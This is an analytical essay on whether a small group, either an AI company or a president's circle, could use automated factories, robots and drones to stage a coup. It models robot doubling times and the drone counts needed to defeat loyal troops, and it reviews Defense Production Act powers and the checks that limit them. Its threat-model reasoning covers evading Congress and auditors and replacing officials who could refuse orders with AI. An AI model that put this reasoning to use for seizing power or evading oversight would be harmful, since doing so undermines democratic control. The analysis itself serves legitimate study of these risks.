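The main weakness is the assumption that machines can do every job. The economists Jones and Tonetti expect the remaining human tasks to be "weak links" that hold back everything else. In their model, automation makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would otherwise be. They call these numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This may be right for a country, but in a company arming for a coup, the people doing the last task could still stop the whole factory by leaving.

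Even with full automation, growth would start slowly, because the present economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that electricity production and other utilities would take about four years to double the first time, and would then grow faster. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months. Reallocation matters less in this estimate than it did in the United States in the 1940s, when it produced most of the surge, because Binder measures growth of the whole economy and keeps consumption at its current level. Converted car plants could still produce many robots early on, as Todd expects, without adding much to the electricity supply.

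### Who would own the output

Binder's detailed model has a planner who decides, at every moment, how much each industry produces and invests, which is more authority than the War Production Board ever had. Binder uses the planner to find the fastest possible path and does not predict that anyone will hold such power. He thinks competition would push companies and countries in the same direction. If it did, the new factories would belong to many owners, and we could not infer what any one of them could do from a forecast that the economy will double in a year.

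He comes closer to the small group in a simpler calculation, where some investors put a share f of GDP into a fully automated sector every year and it reinvests everything it makes. If each dollar of annual output needs k dollars of capital, the time until the sector's output equals a share s of GDP is

T = (1/g) · ln(1 + gks/f)

Binder asks when the sector would match the whole economy, so s is 1. He gets about five years if the investors put in 13 per cent of GDP, roughly everything the United States now spends on physical capital, and about twelve years if they put in 0.1 per cent. Setting g at 0.6 and k at 3 nearly reproduces both answers.

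But a group trying to overpower the state's forces does not need to match the whole economy. The United States spends about 3 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces, so the table also shows how long the sector would take to produce that much.

| Invested each year, % of GDP | Years to match the whole economy | Years to produce 3% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.3 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

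The middle row is the share that the four large technology companies are investing in 2026. If they put all of it into automated factories that worked, they could match the military budget in about two years. This is the most worrying number in the comparison, and it depends less on self-reproduction than one might expect. About half of the capital would still come from outside sellers, who could refuse to sell.

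The calculation also favours the group by assuming that new factories start working at once, that every machine is for sale and that the investors act as one. It leaves out the weapons the state already has. Most importantly, for two years the group has to keep what it builds, and its ownership of the factories is a legal right that the state enforces. Until the group has an army, officials could tax the output, require licences for the robots or send soldiers to take over the plants.

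### Ten doublings

American munitions output doubled about every seven months between 1940 and 1942, but the country was reallocating a huge existing economy. A small group would have to grow from whatever it owned.

If the group started with 10,000 capable robots, about the number Tesla plans to build first for its own training programme, it would need about ten doublings to reach ten million. In the last column, the state instead starts with a thousand times the group's capacity and doubles its own every two years.

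| Doubling time | From 10,000 to 10 million | From 100,000 to 10 million | To catch up with a growing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 7 months | 10 months |

If the number of robots doubles every year, starting with ten times as many saves a little over three years. A group that could buy its first 100,000 robots would therefore gain a lot, and 2026 shipments suggest that this may soon be possible. Growth in the state's capacity matters even more, because the group would never catch up if that capacity also doubled every year.

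The doubling time might also shrink as manufacturers learn. Using cost data from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot stock has to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, ten doublings take 5.4 years. They take two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, and 7.5 years if it doubles after every five. That is a long time to hide millions of robots, but a company that sold them openly would only have to hide its plans for them.

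### Much faster doubling, or much better weapons

The best reply is that a group might not need ten slow doublings. Davidson and Hadshar think robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months using only production methods that exist or once existed. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's work argues that machines a fifth of the size would run about five times as fast, so a miniature economy could double in about five weeks.

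Very fast doubling requires much more than productive machines. Binder gives a formula for what happens when new capital takes time to build. If capital would grow at rate g without delays, and each new plant takes L years to start working, the actual rate r satisfies

r = g · e^(−rL)

With a six-month delay, machines that could otherwise double in three weeks would take almost three months to do so. To double every month, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than $500 of new capital a year with that delay, or about $17 with a one-month delay. Monthly doubling therefore assumes that robots can build and equip whole factories, and the mines and power stations that supply them, within weeks, or that they can do without such factories. Davidson and Hadshar's fastest stage uses nanotechnology, in the form of atomic-scale assembly machines that nobody knows how to make.

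A group with better weapons would depend less on the state's wartime powers. In Forethought's coup scenario, tiny drones neutralise a limited number of officials, which doesn't take an army of millions. Manufacturers made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and Ukrainian makers of small attack drones grew from workshops into an industry producing over two million a year. A group that needed 10,000 drones would have to make less than a tenth of one per cent of the 2025 total. It could make them in an ordinary factory with a few trusted workers or rather clumsy robots, so none of the four wartime powers would matter much.

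This version assumes that AI can design weapons far better than the state's, that the group can test them in secret, and that the state has no comparable AI for defence. Testing may be the hardest part. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that some technologies may not advance much faster until after an industrial expansion, because researchers need physical facilities for their experiments. If advanced weapons are among these technologies, the group would need some of the industrial scale that the weapons were meant to replace.

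It also assumes that the first strike would decide the outcome. The United States needed tens of thousands of aircraft a year because Germany and Japan kept fighting. If enough of the army survived the drones and refused to obey, the group would face a long war against an opponent that could ration steel, draft workers and seize the group's factories.

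## Getting the powers by contract or by office

In a long war against such a group, the American government would ration steel and give its own orders priority mainly under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The Act also complicates the argument's second premise, that only whoever holds the state has command powers. The government routinely lends some of these powers to its contractors, and a president who wanted to keep office illegally would already have them.

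### What Congress kept from the 1940s

The Act began with seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three of them in 1953 and let the rest lapse. Some of the lapsed powers survive in other laws.

| Power | American law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Priority ratings and allocation | Title I of the Act |
| Government finance for plants | Title III of the Act |
| Agreements between competing firms | Title VII of the Act |
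| General requisition of property | Lapsed from the Act in 1953 |
| Ceilings on wages and prices | Lapsed from the Act in 1953 |
| Seizure of a plant that refuses a government order | Still in the draft law of 1948 |
| Conscription | Men must register, but Congress would have to restore the draft |

Title I keeps the wartime ratings but simplifies them to two grades. The defense secretary or his deputy reserves DX for a few urgent programmes, and DO covers most of the military's other orders. A supplier must accept a rated order for something it normally sells, with some exceptions, and can't charge more than it charges other customers. If it can't fill every order on time, it must fill DX orders first, then DO, then unrated ones. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for the parts and materials it needs. The law firm Haynes Boone points to a section that protects firms from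 liability, so a supplier doesn't have to pay damages if a rated order makes it deliver late to a civilian customer.

The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, so this kind of compulsion is routine. Other departments can use ratings too. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that in December the Interior Department adopted its own rules for rated energy orders, which make wilful violations a crime. Allocation is much rarer. Before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough of it without serious disruption. In April 2020 officials used this power to keep masks and gloves in the country.

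Title III lets the government make loans, guarantee them, subsidise producers and promise to buy what they make, much as it did in the 1940s but on a far smaller scale. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since the 2020 budget year, $10 billion of it for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That total is about 0.04 per cent of one year's GDP, compared with 2.3 per cent every year for public war plant in 1941–44.

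Under Title VII, competing firms can make "voluntary agreements" to share information and coordinate production under government supervision. Taking part gives them a defence against antitrust suits. This lifts a legal restriction on cooperation, but it isn't a command power, because no firm has to join.

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. The latest extension, in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, moved the end date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. That was still the date in early December. A few provisions never expire, including those on liability protection and voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

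### A thousand armoured vehicles a month

The Pentagon's 2007 purchase of mine-resistant vehicles is an example of a contractor using the government's priority. Roadside bombs were killing more American troops in Iraq than any other weapon. Several firms already knew how to build vehicles with high, V-shaped hulls that deflected a blast from below, but early in the year they were making only about ten a month. The Marine Corps, which ran the programme for all the services, signed contracts with nine companies in January. In May the defense secretary, Robert Gates, declared the vehicles his department's most urgent purchase, and the department soon gave them a DX rating.

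A truck maker with one of these contracts passed the DX rating on to the suppliers of its armour plate, axles and tyres. Monthly output rose to roughly 80 vehicles in June and more than 1,000 in December.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the rating, because everything else was happening at the same time, as in January 1942, and no unrated programme of similar urgency exists for comparison. Congress's auditors later credited the urgent priority with helping contractors respond, along with proven designs, modest requirements and the decision to test vehicles while factories were already making them. Congress provided more than $20 billion. The Pentagon also helped pay for more tyre capacity and relaxed a rule against foreign armour steel, steps that a rating could not have produced.

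The programme was also small compared with the economy. Even at a million dollars per vehicle, a year's production at the December rate would have cost less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. Ratings work well at that size because they delay only a few other customers. If the government had wanted a hundred times as many vehicles, most of the armour plate would already have been going to DX orders, and the rating would have given as little priority as an A-1 did in 1941.

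### What a contractor can do with a rating

A company that wanted weapons for itself could try to get such a contract, but the rules limit how it could use the rating. It can use the rating only for things it needs to fill the government's order, in the quantities and by the dates it needs them. A firm with a rated order for 1,000 drones can demand 1,000 sets of motors, but it generally can't demand another 1,000 sets for drones it means to keep. It also can't use the rating to buy machine tools or enlarge its factory, the uses a group trying to expand would want most, unless officials separately approve them.

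A contractor would probably gain more from the cover. Underground armies had to hide their workshops, but weapons at a company that makes them for the army would be unlikely to arouse suspicion. The contract would pay for the production line and give the company's engineers practice with explosives and guidance systems. It might also let them test the weapons openly.

In exchange, the company would have government inspectors in its plant and give officials a say in how it used its money. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* describes a presidential order of January 2026 that limits dividends and share buybacks at poorly performing contractors. A Senate committee's bill would go further by making restrictions a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. These rules are meant to speed up deliveries, but they also give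 officials a reason to examine a contractor's accounts.

Premise 2 still holds in this case, with a small correction. A contractor can exercise delegated command power over its suppliers, but only to fill someone else's order, which the government can cancel.

### How the government used the Act in 2026

The war with Iran had used up many missiles. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that the United States may have spent more than half its stock of four critical munitions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied there was a crisis, although he had testified that replacing the missiles could take "months to years".

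In June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that invoked the Act for munitions. It listed problems such as fragile supply chains, limited capacity and parts that take a long time to make (Edwards 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). The memorandum gave Hegseth authority to set up voluntary agreements, rather than ordering firms to produce more. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge of industrial policy at the Pentagon, said he wanted the companies' advice on how to fix the supply chain. Defense Daily reports that the plan took nine months to prepare and would let munitions makers collaborate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive.

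The choice suggests that officials thought they lacked information more than authority. They could already rate any munitions order, but a rating can't help much when several high-priority missile programmes need the same rocket motors. A meeting of the firms might reveal which supplier is delaying them all. It might also help the firms agree to keep prices high, so the law requires the government to supervise.

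The other prominent uses of the Act that year paid for energy projects. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money for refineries. The money comes from $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists other awards, including up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Including the refinery money, these total up to $742 million.

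Roll Call found that officials announced several of the awards alongside Republicans facing difficult elections. This doesn't prove that they chose the projects to help those candidates, since the administration already favoured fossil fuels. But Congress hadn't specified in the law how to spend the money, so officials had a great deal of freedom. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" so far that the Act has become a general tool for intervening in the economy.

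### When the small group is already in office

That freedom matters much more if the people planning a coup are in the executive branch. Suppose a president and a few aides want a force of armed drones that will obey them personally. The defense secretary gives the drone programme a DX rating, and a friendly company gets the contract. Its suppliers must now fill its orders for the programme first. The president declares that the country is short of drone motors and pays for a new motor plant under Title III. Buying or subsidising more than $50 million of capacity to fix one shortage normally takes an act of Congress, but the president can waive that requirement in a national emergency, or on finding that a shortfall would severely harm defence. The Congressional Research Service says presidents do so fairly often. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production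 Act* (2026) notes that Trump used the waiver in his April determination on oil refining.

The plotters might break no law until they secretly changed who controls the drones or used them against opponents. Before then, they would be buying weapons that the Pentagon already wants. The argument from command powers doesn't cover such a plot, and its success would depend on the people and institutions that limit a president.

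Congress's strongest check is its control of funding, because a waiver removes a limit on spending but provides no money. The stopgap budget that runs until December 11, 2026 bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates without a specific exception, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains. The White House asked for exceptions, but Defense Daily's *Senate’s CR Has Ship Construction Exemption, Forgoes White House’s Battleship, Munitions Requests* reports that the Senate's proposal left out money for several munitions efforts. The final votes were 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

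The administration also wanted much larger sums. It sought $53.6 billion for drones, $47 billion for munitions and $113 billion for the industrial base through a budget bill that needed only Republican votes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress hadn't passed the bill by mid-November, after elections that gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027.

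A determined president can get around this check to some extent. In 2019 Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than he had asked for. He took billions more from military accounts, partly by declaring a national emergency, and the Supreme Court let him spend $2.5 billion of it while opponents were still suing. That much money would have made little difference to production in 1942, even adjusted for the size of the economy. But Ukraine pays around $500 for a small attack drone. At that price $2.5 billion would buy five million, though the real number would be much lower because American contractors charge far more. Still, Congress has less control over a force of cheap weapons than over a fleet of bombers.

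The Act's expiry date is a weaker check than it looks. Haynes Boone explains that contracts and commitments made before a lapse stay valid, so plotters who placed orders before then would keep them. Congress has let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, through the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush used other laws, including the draft law of 1948, to keep military priorities in force.

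Congress may soon tighten the Act. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend it to 2031, allow ratings only in a declared emergency or disaster, and abolish the waivers. It would also bar Title III aid to any firm in which the president or close family own 20 per cent or more. The limit on ratings might achieve little, because presidents declare emergencies easily and dozens are in force at any time. Abolishing the waivers would matter more, but the bill would also stop requiring an act of Congress above $50 million, and require only that committees be notified once spending passed $100 million.

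Courts could stop an abuse if somebody brought a case. In *Youngstown*, the steel companies sued because Truman had taken control of their mills. A motor supplier with a rated order has less reason to sue, because it gets its usual price and protection from liability, and it doesn't know what the customer plans to do. A civilian customer whose motors arrive late might complain, but a judge would probably see an ordinary defence programme.

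The officials who carry out the orders are better placed to notice something wrong. Contracting officers, test engineers and auditors would handle the drones or the paperwork, and soldiers would have to take delivery. The president can remove some of them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, who investigate wrongdoing inside departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Oversight of the Act has also been weak. Congress created a committee in 2009 to coordinate the Act's use and told the president to appoint an executive director, but no president ever did.

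If AI did the auditing and testing, this check would be even weaker, because a few people might control the systems that replaced hundreds of officials who could have refused. This is the central worry in Forethought's report, and a shortage of steel or workers wouldn't prevent it. *War on the Rocks' The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can't legally force a disobedient executive to follow a statute and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. These take time and work only while enough officials accept Congress's decisions.

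### The state against an AI company

The same powers look more reassuring if the plotters run a company and the government wants to stop them. The government might first use them to find out what the company is doing. The Act lets the president demand information from firms, and in October 2023 President Joe Biden used this power to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The maximum fine for refusing such a demand is $10,000, which would be trivial for a large AI company, though the law also allows a prison sentence.

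Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude was already running on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's terms did not allow the Pentagon to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February Hegseth gave the company until the end of that week to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed in a public statement on February 26 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, or to label the company a supply-chain risk. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because the Pentagon would be labeling Anthropic a security risk while treating Claude as essential to national security.

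Anthropic refused, and the government did not carry out its threat to use the Act. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

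It is unclear whether the Act would have worked, and no court has settled the question. The Act can require a company to accept an order for something it sells, but a supplier may turn down a rated order if it doesn't make the product or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were part of its usual terms, and that a model without safeguards was a product it had never sold. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under the terms any defence contractor accepts.

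The government also reportedly placed one of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Fable 5, under a temporary export control. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends a product abroad or, in many cases, shares the technology with foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose one by writing to the company, without first notifying the public. An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration withdrew it that May. A company under an export control can lose foreign customers and money, but it keeps its models, computers and factories, so the control would do little to stop a group arming at home.

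These cases are weak evidence of how a state would treat a company secretly building weapons. Anthropic argued openly about the terms of a contract, and the government knew exactly what it wanted from the company. To stop a secret plot, officials would have to become suspicious early enough, then deny the company supplies or take over its plants. Ratings are poorly suited to doing either, because they have little effect on a buyer unless materials are scarce.

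The dispute also shows a drawback of strengthening these powers. If the plotters are in office, one check on them is a supplier that refuses to remove limits on how officials use its AI. A law that let the government override such a refusal would help it control a dangerous company, but would also help a president who wanted AI without restrictions.

### How few troops a coup needs

People who stage coups rarely outproduce anyone, which is an objection to the comparison with wartime production. In 1969 Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the king of Libya with about 70 officers and soldiers at the centre of the plot. They took the radio station and key buildings while the king was abroad, and the rest of the army accepted the result. If a coup needs so few people, a group might need only a few thousand good drones, and it would not matter whether the group could match the arms output of 1942.

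Small coups usually succeed because other soldiers stand aside. Most officers don't want to fight their own side, so they wait to see who is winning, and a group that looks as if it has won may never have to fight them. If other soldiers don't stand aside, even a much larger force can lose. By the general staff's count, about 8,600 Turkish soldiers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the armed forces, joined a coup attempt in July 2016, with dozens of aircraft and tanks. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by video call that night, most commanders stayed loyal, and crowds confronted the soldiers in the streets. The attempt had failed by the next day.

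A company's leaders would find it harder than a colonel to get the army to stand aside. Gaddafi's men wore the army's uniform and could pass as its new commanders, while a technology company's drones would look like an attack on the country. Killing senior officials might anger the remaining commanders instead of persuading them that the fight was over. The group would therefore have to be ready to hold off any forces that stayed loyal to the old government.

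The size of that part matters far more than the size of the first strike. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Suppose the first strike takes 10,000 drones, and the group then needs ten more for every soldier who fights back. Both drone figures are invented, and the example leaves out the other side's tanks, aircraft and air defences.

| Share of active-duty troops who fight | Drones needed | Time to supply them at Ukraine's planned 2025 rate |
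|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Less than a day |
| 1 per cent | 140,000 | 11 days |
| 5 per cent | 660,000 | 8 weeks |
| 50 per cent | 6.5 million | 17 months |

The last column assumes 4.5 million drones a year. One ordinary factory could make enough if almost nobody resists, but if half the army resists, the group needs more than a year of output from a whole national industry, ready before the first day. Between those cases, the number needed depends on how many drones it takes to stop a determined soldier and on whether the group's AI is much better than the army's. A group that could take control of the army's own automated weapons would need fewer drones, because the loyal side could no longer use those weapons.

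The first rows of the table are much more plausible for a president, since soldiers are used to obeying him and many would not learn until later that an order was unlawful. A company would more likely end up in the lower rows. It would also have trouble replacing the drones it lost, because once the fighting started, its suppliers would have to decide whether it was the new government or a criminal group. If they decided it was the government, the company would gain the power to place rated orders. Otherwise, it would have only its own factories and stockpiles.
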